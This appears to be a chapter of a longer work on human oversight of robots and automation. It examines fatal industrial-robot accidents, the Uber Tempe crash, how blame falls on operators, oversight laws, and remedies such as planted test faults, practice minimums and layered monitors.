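The death of Regina Elsea is unusually well documented, because a security camera recorded the hour before it and her employer later made admissions in court. Elsea was 20 and had worked for about three months at Ajin USA, which makes parts for Hyundai and Kia cars. Robots there welded dashboards inside gated cells. Dust from the welding stuck to the sensors that detected parts, so workers regularly entered the cells to wipe the sensors by hand.

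*JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a decision by a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears disputes over OSHA citations, describes the company's written procedure. Workers had to put the robots on hold, switch them to manual mode and open a gate that deactivated them. Each person then had to hang a lock on the gate to keep it open, even if others had already hung theirs.

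The camera recorded what people actually did on 18 June 2016. The times are from the start of the footage:

- 45:55: Elsea walks past a supervisor and enters a cell without using a lock.
- 50:05 to 53:25: Another employee, Elsea again and a team leader each enter a cell in the same way.
- 1:00:00: Workers and managers gather at cell A900, where a machine has stopped because of a sensor fault, and go in without locks.
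- 1:00:54: The supervisor joins them.
- 1:01:21: Elsea follows. Within about nine seconds a robot arm starts up and crushes her against another machine, a foot and a half from her supervisor.

She died the next day. Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking a safety standard and admitted that proper lockout would have prevented her death. Ajin's managers had known about the problem for at least 20 months. An October 2014 email warned that some of them condoned the practice, and another in 2015 called it "an ongoing issue that has not been addressed by management".

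An OSHA inspector had toured the plant in March 2016 without seeing anyone skip lockout. Workers may have been more careful while he was there, or he may have seen few people enter a cell. Either way, the camera showed ordinary practice much better than his visit did.

Other parts of the story have weaker support. The World Socialist Web Site's *Auto parts company ordered to pay $1.5 million* (2020) reports that the crew called maintenance and nobody came, and that the crew had a quota of 420 dashboard frames a shift but rarely reached 350. The outlet is openly partisan, and neither claim is among the admissions the judge quoted. In OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023), a regional official says the company "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production", which fits the article but is one side's view of the case. The quoted admissions also don't explain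 what started the robot.

Most robot accidents are much less well documented. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant, also in Goseong, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him while he was checking the robot. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reported that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables. But a police official quoted in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) denied this. The official said that security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, and that the box had probably triggered it. If so, the sensor had correctly detected a box.

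The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) adds that early evidence pointed to human error, although police were still checking for defects. Even if the worker made a mistake, that doesn't explain why the robot could move at full force with somebody in reach.

### Why people skip the lock

Locking out a robot for every small stop can greatly reduce output. If an Ajin shift lasted eight hours, the quota of 420 frames meant one every 69 seconds. Adding two minutes of lockout to each of 20 stops would then reduce output by about 35 frames, half the difference between the quota and the 350 frames the crew reportedly struggled to reach.

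The danger is much harder to see than the lost frames. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* says that workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, and that supervisors had not effectively enforced the lockout rule for at least two years. If those 15 minutes were typical, workers would have made 160 unprotected entries in an eight-hour shift, or 80,000 in two years of 250 shifts each.

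This estimate is very rough, because the quarter of an hour may have been unusually bad and one death is too few to give a reliable rate. But if the risk were one death in 80,000 entries, a worker who skipped lockout ten times a shift would work 32 years, on average, before being killed. Skipping lockout would save time immediately, and nearly every worker's experience would suggest that it was safe. A supervisor who insisted on lockout would get fewer frames built every day, to prevent an accident he would probably never have seen.

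More training may not change this much, since Ajin's managers already knew the rule and the reason for it. Reducing how often workers enter the cells would help more. Workers could reach some of Ajin's sensors from the front of a cell, through a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the robot when something breaks them. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear was out of reach from there, and no light curtain guarded it. If the designers had put the sensor near the front, or kept the dust off it, she would have had no reason to go in.

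### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part, which ISO (2025) revised for the first time since 2011, deals with whole cells and the work done in them. It covers people who maintain, repair and program robots as well as those who run them. The requirements most relevant to Grace concern:

- hazardous energy;
- preventing people from becoming trapped inside the protected space;
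- protection from unexpected start-up;
- the interlocks and reset functions that control a restart;
- instructions for maintenance, emergencies and remote interventions.

The revision also brings in the rules for robots that share a space with people and adds cybersecurity requirements. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) explains that a cell doesn't need a fence if something else protects people, such as light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions.

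Remote interventions deserve attention because a person who resets a robot from another building can't look through the gate to check that everyone is out. The mistake suspected in Goseong would be easier to make remotely.

The standard is mainly for the firms that make robots and build them into production lines, and machinery law determines whether they must follow it. It can lead them to provide a better gate or a safer reset button. But Ajin already had a gate that deactivated the robots, a place to hang the locks and a written procedure with photographs, but no managers who would stop the line until people used them.

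### Guarding or oversight

These accidents might seem to have little to do with human oversight. Grace noticed the fault at once, needed no rare skill to wipe a sensor, and didn't have to act within seconds. If the robot had been unable to start while she was inside, what she knew about it wouldn't have mattered.

None of these deaths is good evidence for Bainbridge's claims that people are poor at monitoring automation and that their skills fade without use, and better safeguards would have prevented many of the deaths. But they do support her claim that some faults will still need a person to handle them.

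Guards, though, work best against people who wander in by accident. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a report on an early American robot death, judged that the protection around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate entry. Grace goes in deliberately because clearing the fault is her job. A higher fence would only slow her down, unless she could clear the fault from outside.

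The suspected mistake in Goseong was also a failure of oversight. If the police are right, the man who pressed reset did not know the current state of the cell. Bainbridge expected this problem when people have to act on a process they have not been following. A sensor that detected anyone inside the cell could have blocked the restart even though he lacked this knowledge.

Such a sensor would help only if it stayed switched on. Ronald Adams died in April 2025 when a robot arm pinned him at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, citing the Detroit News, reports his family's claim, made in a lawsuit, that somebody had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism on the machine he was repairing. The claim is not a finding, and the family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. If the claim is true, leaving the mechanism on could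 have protected him.

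## Who is held responsible

The lawsuit by Ronald Adams's family is about a safety mechanism that somebody may have bypassed. When a robot hurts a bystander while an operator is supposed to be watching it, a simpler explanation is that the operator failed to step in.

Suppose Omar supervises twelve delivery robots on one screen. One of them drifts into a cycle lane without raising an alarm and knocks a cyclist off her bike. Its camera picture was in front of Omar for 40 seconds before the collision, in a frame the size of a playing card. The company's report says that he failed to intervene, which is true, but it may still be unfair to blame him. The argument that it is unfair has three steps:

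1. People deserve blame for not preventing harm only if they had a real chance to know about it and to act.
2. The operator's role often gives them no such chance.
3. The blame should therefore move to the people who designed the role, who chose the number of robots, the display and the alarms.

This argument is about blame, not compensation. The company or its insurer could pay the cyclist in full even if nobody had done anything wrong. Blame affects who loses a job, whom prosecutors charge and what the company changes afterwards.

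### Did the operator have a chance?

The first step needs an amendment, because people can give up their chance to intervene in advance. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't see the pedestrian in front of him, but we still blame him for setting out exhausted. If Omar had taken a sleeping pill before his shift, being asleep when the robot drifted would not excuse him. The amendment also applies to companies, since a manager who gives one person twelve robots to watch has reduced the chance of a rescue in advance.

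The second step is an empirical claim, and the experiments on monitoring support a weaker version of it. Even after two hours, Mackworth's watchers caught far more signals than they missed. Most operators probably have some chance, though not a good one, of catching a silent failure.

That makes it hard to infer neglect from a missed fault. Suppose that at any moment 90% of operators are paying attention, and that the rest miss 80% of faults. The table covers 1,000 easy faults, of which attentive operators miss 1%, and 1,000 hard faults, of which they miss 30%.

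| | Missed by attentive operators | Missed by inattentive operators | Share of misses due to inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy fault | 9 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 90% |
| Hard fault | 270 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 23% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. An operator who missed an easily visible fault was probably not looking. But when the design makes a fault hard to see, most operators who miss it will have been doing their job, so the company needs other evidence, such as a recording, before it accuses anyone of neglect.

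The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Showing that Omar had no real chance clears him, but it doesn't show that anybody else was at fault. For the designers to be at fault, they must also have had a chance to know and to act. They often did, because Bainbridge's warnings have been in print since 1983 and whoever set the number of robots at twelve could have set it at four. But a robot may be the work of hundreds of people who each contributed a little, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. Blaming one person also needn't reduce the blame another deserves. A manager can deserve all the blame for creating a bad job while the operator deserves blame for neglecting it.

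Omar accepted the duty and is paid for it, as a company might point out, so he is obliged to make an honest effort and to speak up if he can't follow twelve pictures at once. But accepting the duty doesn't make him able to follow them. The cyclist didn't agree to any of this, and Omar's own consent would count for more if he had known what he was agreeing to. A new operator is much less likely than the company to have heard how often people miss rare faults.

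The better reply is that some operators plainly neglect the job. An operator who watches a film instead of the robots can't use the difficulty of monitoring them as an excuse. The role may help explain this behavior, because people with nothing to do tend to find something, but that explanation only reduces the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator of an automated system, as the nearest person, can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation. She named the idea after a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside.

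One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the system, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

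Elish's other main case is Air France 447, and her details bear on whether the pilots had a real chance to know what was happening. When the aircraft's nose was far too high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two pilots' controls weren't linked, so neither could feel the other pushing the opposite way.

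She also points to how regulators certify autopilots. American guidance treats an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests they did so partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press took an interest, and partly because the technicians could only have known about the overdoses if patients complained of pain. The operator seems most likely to get the blame when an accident makes the news immediately and the operator knew something was wrong.

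Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, not about legal liability. We also can't tell from a few famous accidents how often operators are blamed unfairly. To say that blame was misplaced, we first have to decide where it belonged, which depends on who could have known and who could have acted. Her third case, a crash in Arizona, is much harder to decide than the other two.

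### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a Volvo it had converted to drive itself in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. Days later, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault.

Investigators took until November 2019 to finish. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

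| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected anyone | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
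| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The one-second delay was meant to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator got no signal when the delay began, so for her this was a silent failure until a fifth of a second before impact.

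The driver's phone account began streaming a television show at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached the public road, and was still streaming it when the car crashed at 9:58. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console where the phone was, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her. Arizona law forbids watching television while driving, and the company's rules did too.

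The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to save her. The lower figure assumes that the operator would first have seen her as the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of seeing her.

This seems slightly too strict. The investigators allowed 2.1 seconds for the car to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at full speed. On the same figures, an operator could have started braking about 2.6 seconds after the bend and still stopped short, ignoring the brief delay before the brakes grip. That still leaves little time, given that drivers in the takeover experiments took 2.72 seconds on average even after a signal. But this operator was supposed to be watching already, with her foot above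 the brake, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

She had a real chance to intervene, but gave it up by starting a television show before the car left for the public road. Boredom that evening can't explain that choice, but months of uneventful driving might. She had ridden the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The investigators called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but the research on complacency concerns people who check too little while busy with assigned work, not people watching a show.

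The company had had more chances, over a longer period:

- It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its braking avoided Herzberg in 17 and cut the speed below 10 mph in the others, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.
- About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road.
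- It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the video. There is no sign that anyone had ever checked hers.
- It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

The company also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. That was a small share of its operators, 254 of whom worked in Tempe alone. But supervisors usually looked at the video only after somebody had reported a problem, so nobody knows how many they would have caught by checking routinely.

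The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors the company's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all resulting from its inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

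In March 2019, eight months before the investigators reported, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

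The Tempe operator was therefore not blameless, but the case still shows how blame can stop at the nearest person. The operator made one bad choice that is easy to describe to a jury. The company's choices were made over months by many people, and each had a technical or commercial reason. Yet the company is more at fault when judged by who could have known and who could have acted. It could have brought back the second operator at any time. After the crash it did so, and it also turned the Volvo's automatic braking back on and added a camera that raised an alert when an operator looked away.

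A company's responsibility can also be hard to assign later. The investigators' one recommendation to Uber's self-driving division was to finish building a proper safety management system. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer bought the division after the investigation, and the agency closed the recommendation in April 2024.

### How laws divide the duty

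Legislators can settle some of this in advance by deciding who has to do what before anybody is hurt. The main laws on overseeing robots and AI divide the work between makers, companies and operators in different ways:

| Law | Main duties | Proof that the person can do the job |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them; companies assign competent people | Competence required, but no test of it |
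| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of autonomous mobile machines give the supervisor information, alerts and a way to stop them | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car gives enough warning of a takeover and copes if nobody responds | An ordinary driving licence |
| California's rules for driverless testing | Companies train their remote operators | The company's own certificate, plus the right licence |
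| US federal law | No specific standard for remote operators as of March 2026 | None |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design their systems for effective oversight and to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires companies that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people keep that competence when the AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify it. Most of the rules for road vehicles are in separate EU laws.

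These duties don't yet apply. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is more specific about robots. It requires makers of autonomous mobile machines to provide, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of where the machine is and what it is doing, and alert them when a dangerous situation requires them to step in. The machine must not run unless this function is active. Omar's playing-card pictures might well fall short of these requirements. But a product law can't ensure that the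 supervisor is competent or has only one screen to watch.

Britain's Act comes closest to following the argument about a fair chance. The Act calls the person on board the user-in-charge. A car with a user-in-charge can be approved as self-driving only if it makes its requests to take over noticeable, leaves enough time to respond, and deals safely with the situation if the person doesn't. Until the time to respond runs out, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a separate authorised firm is responsible for it. If Nadia's car ran into the lorry without ever asking her to take over, prosecutors could not charge her with careless driving for being on her phone.

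The British immunity would not have helped the operator in Tempe, whose car was a prototype and whose only job was to watch. The user-in-charge needs a licence and must be fit to drive, but a driving test examines people who are already driving, so passing it doesn't show that someone can look up from a phone and take control of a car on a motorway. The government has said it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

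American rules vary by state. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval to test self-driving cars at the time of the Tempe crash, and still did not when the investigators reported. California did require approval, and its 2018 rules for cars with nobody inside also required companies to train remote operators and certify that each had completed the training and held the right class of licence. Certification by the employer is better than nothing, but it does not guarantee safe oversight. Uber's operator in the Tempe crash had completed three weeks of training, which included dummies crossing in front of the car.

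NTSB counted 16 developers that had filed a voluntary safety self-assessment by late 2019, when 62 held testing permits in California alone. It asked the federal road safety regulator to make the assessments compulsory and to check whether they included adequate monitoring of operators. More than six years later, after the seven robotaxi and truck companies had replied, Senator Markey's office (2026) was still calling for federal regulation of remote operators. It announced a bill that would set standards for operators' qualifications, their location and the delay on the video link, and require companies to report on the operators' work. Of these measures, the qualification standards would come nearest to requiring proof of ability, but how near would depend on whether they required a licence or a demonstration.

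None of these laws requires anyone to show by testing that the operator can catch and correct the failures they are there to handle. Such a requirement is possible, since American regulators already make nuclear reactor operators pass an operating test every year.

### Oversight on paper

A law that requires an overseer without checking that the overseer can do the job may be worse than no requirement. Green (2021) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which covers software that courts, police forces and welfare agencies use to make decisions about people. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person be free to depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the machine,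 understands it and doesn't rely on it too heavily.

Green argues that the evidence is against all three. A company or agency can get around the first by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. People who do have discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, which increased detention and racial disparities. Explanations are supposed to make oversight meaningful, but they sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more.

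His second objection follows from this. If people can't oversee a system, the rule still leads everyone to believe that somebody is doing so, and agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Under the rule, when a system does harm, the blame falls on the frontline worker who was meant to catch the error, not on the leaders who bought the system.

This could happen with robots too. Suppose a city will license a fleet of delivery robots only if it is expected to cause no more than five injuries a year. Without oversight, the robots would cause ten. The company promises that its operators will catch 80% of the dangerous failures, leaving two injuries a year, and the city grants the licence. The operators catch only 30%, and seven people are hurt. The operators prevented three injuries, but the city would not have licensed the fleet without the promise of oversight, and the other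 seven injuries would not have happened.

This doesn't show that oversight rules always backfire. If the city would have licensed the robots anyway, even weak operators are a gain. Green also mentions an evaluation of a Pennsylvania child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. His evidence is mostly about predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, but an operator can see that a robot is in the wrong lane. The objection is therefore weaker for visible faults that leave the operator time to act, and about as strong for hidden ones that develop in seconds.

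He proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency rather than removing the person. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to make a written case that the system is suitable and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve that case. If the system is too unreliable to run without a person, and nobody can show that a person makes it safe, the agency shouldn't use it.

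Uber would have found such a test hard to pass in 2017. Before removing the second operator from its cars, the company would have had to show that one person, working alone at night on a loop she had already travelled dozens of times, would reliably notice a failure that came without warning, and notice it in time to brake. It could have begun by reviewing the recordings from its own cameras.

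## Keeping people able to step in, or doing without them

Suppose Omar's company tests its operators after the cyclist's accident, finds that they miss about half of all silent failures, and can afford only one remedy. A steering simulator would be a poor choice, because Omar never got as far as steering. If he misses robots mainly when he is on the phone, he needs less other work. If he looks at a drifting robot and sees nothing wrong, he needs a better display or more experience of what a drifting robot looks like.

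### Planting faults for people to find

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so airports add fake ones using a technique called threat image projection. Software merges a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and when the screener flags it, a message explains that it was a test. A robot company could do much the same by briefly replacing an operator's live picture with a recording of a robot in a cycle lane.

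This is likely to help, because volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed far fewer when tools were common. Wolfe's team later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved people's searches for rare ones afterwards. Much of the gain came from people being more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms and isn't worthwhile if every report sends a van across town.

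Planted faults could also teach Omar to assume that any fault he sees is a test. If his robots fail silently once a month and the company plants two faults in each of his 20 monthly shifts, 40 of the 41 faults he could see are tests. Airports avoid this problem by revealing the test only after the screener has responded, and the company should likewise make Omar press the stop button before telling him whether the fault was real. It should also keep the recordings short, because he can't see the real robot while he is watching one. The company can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

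### Watching the operator

A camera that sounds an alert when the operator looks away would have caught the driver in Tempe, and Uber fitted one after the crash. Such a camera would not detect someone who looks at the right place without taking in what they see, as the people who rechecked circuit boards after a robot seem to have done.

Other systems use adaptive automation, which measures how well the operator is doing and adjusts the automation to suit. A review published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a 2009 experiment in which students supervised several unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. For some students, software took over target recognition only when they began to miss changes on a map. They then noticed more changes than students who had the software all the time, and they reported a lighter workload. *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis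 of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

The software in that experiment gave people more help when they did badly. That suits an operator who has too much to do, but more automation would probably make things worse for one who has stopped paying attention because nothing is happening. A falling score alone doesn't show the company which problem the operator has. If the score hovers around the threshold, the automation could also keep switching on and off. Heart and brain signals are another possible measure, but according to the NRC review, they can change very quickly, ordinary movement interferes with them, and it is unclear whether they would be usable in a working control room.

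### Ten minutes back in charge

The opposite approach is to give the task back to a person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested it with a desktop flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiment, in which the automated routine looked after the engine readings. There were three sessions of 30 minutes, and the researchers compared these arrangements:

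- some people took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, whatever their record;
- some took it over at the same point, but only if they had been monitoring badly;
- the rest left it to the routine throughout.

Everyone was poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could get the task back detected significantly more failures than before. The NRC review reports a relative improvement of about 66%, so someone who had been catching 30 failures in 100 would then have caught about 50 and still missed half.

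The remedy took only ten of the experiment's 90 minutes. Handing the task only to people who were monitoring badly also worked, which matters to a company that doesn't want to interrupt its best operators. But only 40 minutes of the experiment remained after the manual period, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts for a whole shift or a month. The people who never took over also had no interruption of any kind, so some of the gain may have come from the change of activity, or from a reminder that engines fail, rather than from doing the work.

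The participants were not professionals, and this was the only experiment the NRC reviewers could find that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failures. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a little manual work makes people better monitors. But switching back and forth can also disrupt performance. In another study in the review, students played the video game Tetris, and both adding and removing an aid that showed where a block would land disrupted their play.

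### Showing what comes next

An operator who has noticed a fault needs to know what the robot was doing and what it will do next. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human–robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers. The requirements include keeping the person informed of the automation's status, explaining the reasoning behind a suggestion, and telling the person when there is too little data to make one. Mavridou and colleagues sorted the requirements and asked five specialists to judge the result, but they did not test whether robots that meet the requirements are easier to rescue. A robot can also report that it has too little data only if it detects the problem, which it does not do in a silent failure.

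Designers can also keep operators informed by leaving them some of the decisions. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which one control room could run up to 12 small reactors, which required a lot of automation. When NRC reviewers visited in 2016, the unfinished design divided the start-up of a reactor into stages. Operators had to confirm that each stage had gone correctly before starting the next one themselves. If an automatic sequence failed, a red box appeared around its symbol on the screen.

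Experiments offer some support for this approach. In one described in the review, students managed a simulated environmental control system with a fault-finding aid that gave no support in a tenth of the trials. They coped more consistently in those trials if the aid had normally just guided their search for faults than if it had made the diagnosis for them. In a driving study, an aid that steered continuously harmed people's own lane-keeping more than aids that left them to hold the lane part of the time. The approach also slows the work, and a person who confirms hundreds of correct stages may stop reading them, as people do when they approve an AI agent's requests.

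An early warning gives the operator time to understand the situation. Designers can calculate how early it must come from how long the operator needs. If an operator needs 40 seconds to answer a call and look around, and the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, the warning must come at least 60 metres before the obstacle. If the cameras can make out a blocked pavement only 15 metres ahead, the operator gets 10 seconds.

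A delivery robot can stand still for the other 30 seconds, but a car on a motorway can't. In 40 seconds the car travels much farther than its sensors reach, so a 40-second warning has to come from a map, a traffic service or another vehicle that has already met the obstacle. Such warnings will be wrong more often, for example when workmen have cleared the roadworks since the map was last updated, and drivers may learn to ignore them.

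### Practice, and what it costs

Simulators are the obvious remedy for lost skill, since an operator can crash a simulated robot without doing any harm. They can also produce failures that an operator might not meet in ten years of work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in medical education by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation combined with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. But a simulated street contains only the kerbs and gates that its designers put there, so exercises may not replace the variety of ordinary work, though this probably differs from task to task.

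Varying how much of the work the machine does during training may help. In a 2003 study described in the NRC review, trainees ran a simulated chemical plant mostly by hand, mostly with high automation, or with a level of automation that varied between trials. The last group understood the role of the automation best.

People who do real work by hand meet surprises that nobody designed. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in their normal flights, and NuScale planned to have its operators periodically do automated tasks by hand. But airlines can easily ignore encouragement. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation stay proficient without it.

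The cost of manual work rises with the number of robots per person. If the company wants operators to steer a certain share of all trips by hand, this takes up:

share of operator's time = robots per operator × share of trips steered by hand

Steering 5% of trips by hand takes an operator with one robot three minutes an hour, but it takes Omar, who has twelve, 36 minutes, during which he can't watch the other eleven properly. The company could cut the share to 1%, which would take him about seven minutes an hour and still give him more practice than the operator with one robot. But it would have to pay someone to cover for him. Practice on real pavements also exposes pedestrians to an operator who may be rusty, so it makes sense to use the simulator first.

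### Minimum practice in reactors and airliners

Some regulators set the minimum amount of practice themselves. *Licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a power reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay on active duty. That averages a little over four hours a week. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning.

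An operator can meet the minimum hours by spending seven quiet shifts watching a steady reactor, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines "actively performing" the job as holding a position on the shift crew that requires a licence. On its own, this rule would do more to keep operators familiar with the plant than to keep them able to handle an emergency.

Other rules fill much of the gap. Operators take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. They also rehearse a long list of events, on a simulator where necessary. They practice for losses of coolant and of electrical power every year. Every two years they practice for the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, which is the kind of situation Bainbridge worried about.

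The rule for airline pilots is much less demanding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and a pilot may do them in an approved simulator. It does not require flying by hand at other times. Takeoffs and landings would not have given the Air France crew practice at flying by hand at 35,000 feet, where they got into trouble.

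A pilot who misses the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings while a check pilot watches. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach in the lowest visibility that the airline is authorised for. The check pilot can demand further manoeuvres. The recency rule requires none of this from a pilot who makes three routine landings, though separate rules on training and checking apply to everyone.

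### A minimum for robot operators

A simple copy of the reactor rule would require Omar to spend so many hours a quarter at his screen. He already spends far more than that, and it didn't help the cyclist. A useful minimum would count or test the particular things an operator is there to do, with the automation switched off or giving wrong answers:

| Job | What to measure | What hours on duty would miss |
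|---|---|---|
| Watching delivery robots | Share of planted silent faults caught, and false alarms | Whether the operator sees anything |
| Answering a robotaxi's questions | Share of wrong answers on recorded scenes, including rare ones such as school buses | Approval without reading |
| Remote driving | Recent recoveries by hand, without a suggested path | Skill that has faded |
| Taking over a moving car | Time until the car is under control and the driver can say what is around it | A fast grab at the wheel |
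| Clearing faults in a robot cell | Share of entries, on video, with a lock in place | A rule that everyone knows and nobody follows |

The test needs enough planted faults to show whether an operator meets the standard. Suppose the company wants operators who catch at least 90% of silent faults. Omar is shown ten and catches them all. At 95% confidence, his true rate could still be as low as 74%, because an operator with that rate would catch ten out of ten about one time in 20. He would need to catch 29 in a row to rule out a rate below 90%. Spread over a year, that is about one planted fault every 12 or 13 days, which adds little work.

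But a perfect score is a harsh standard. An operator who catches 98% of faults would score 29 out of 29 only a little more than half the time. The company would do better to allow a few misses in a longer test, or to pool the operators' results and judge the arrangement as a whole. A regulator would also want the pooled figure before licensing twelve robots per operator, because it would show whether the job is possible. Individual scores are useful for identifying operators who need help.

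### Who notices when the monitor fails?

When people monitor a robot poorly, an automatic monitor can help, such as a second position sensor that stops the robot when the two readings disagree. But as Bainbridge objected, somebody then has to notice when the monitor fails. If a second monitor watches the first, somebody has to notice when the second one fails.

Each added monitor also makes the person's job harder. Suppose Omar's robots together have one silent failure per shift. A monitor that catches 95% of the failures leaves him one every 20 shifts, or about one a month. Adding a second monitor, equally good and fully independent, leaves him one every 400 shifts, or nearly two years of work. The robots are much safer, but nobody could expect Omar to be ready for a failure that rare.

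Monitors are seldom fully independent, either. Suppose that 2 in every 100 faults are invisible to both monitors because they share a muddy camera. Each still misses 5% of faults overall, but together they now miss about 2.1%, and Omar gets a fault every 48 shifts instead of every 400. A third monitor using the same camera would raise that only to 50. A cheap sensor of another kind, such as a switch in the wheel that detects a drop off the kerb, would help more.

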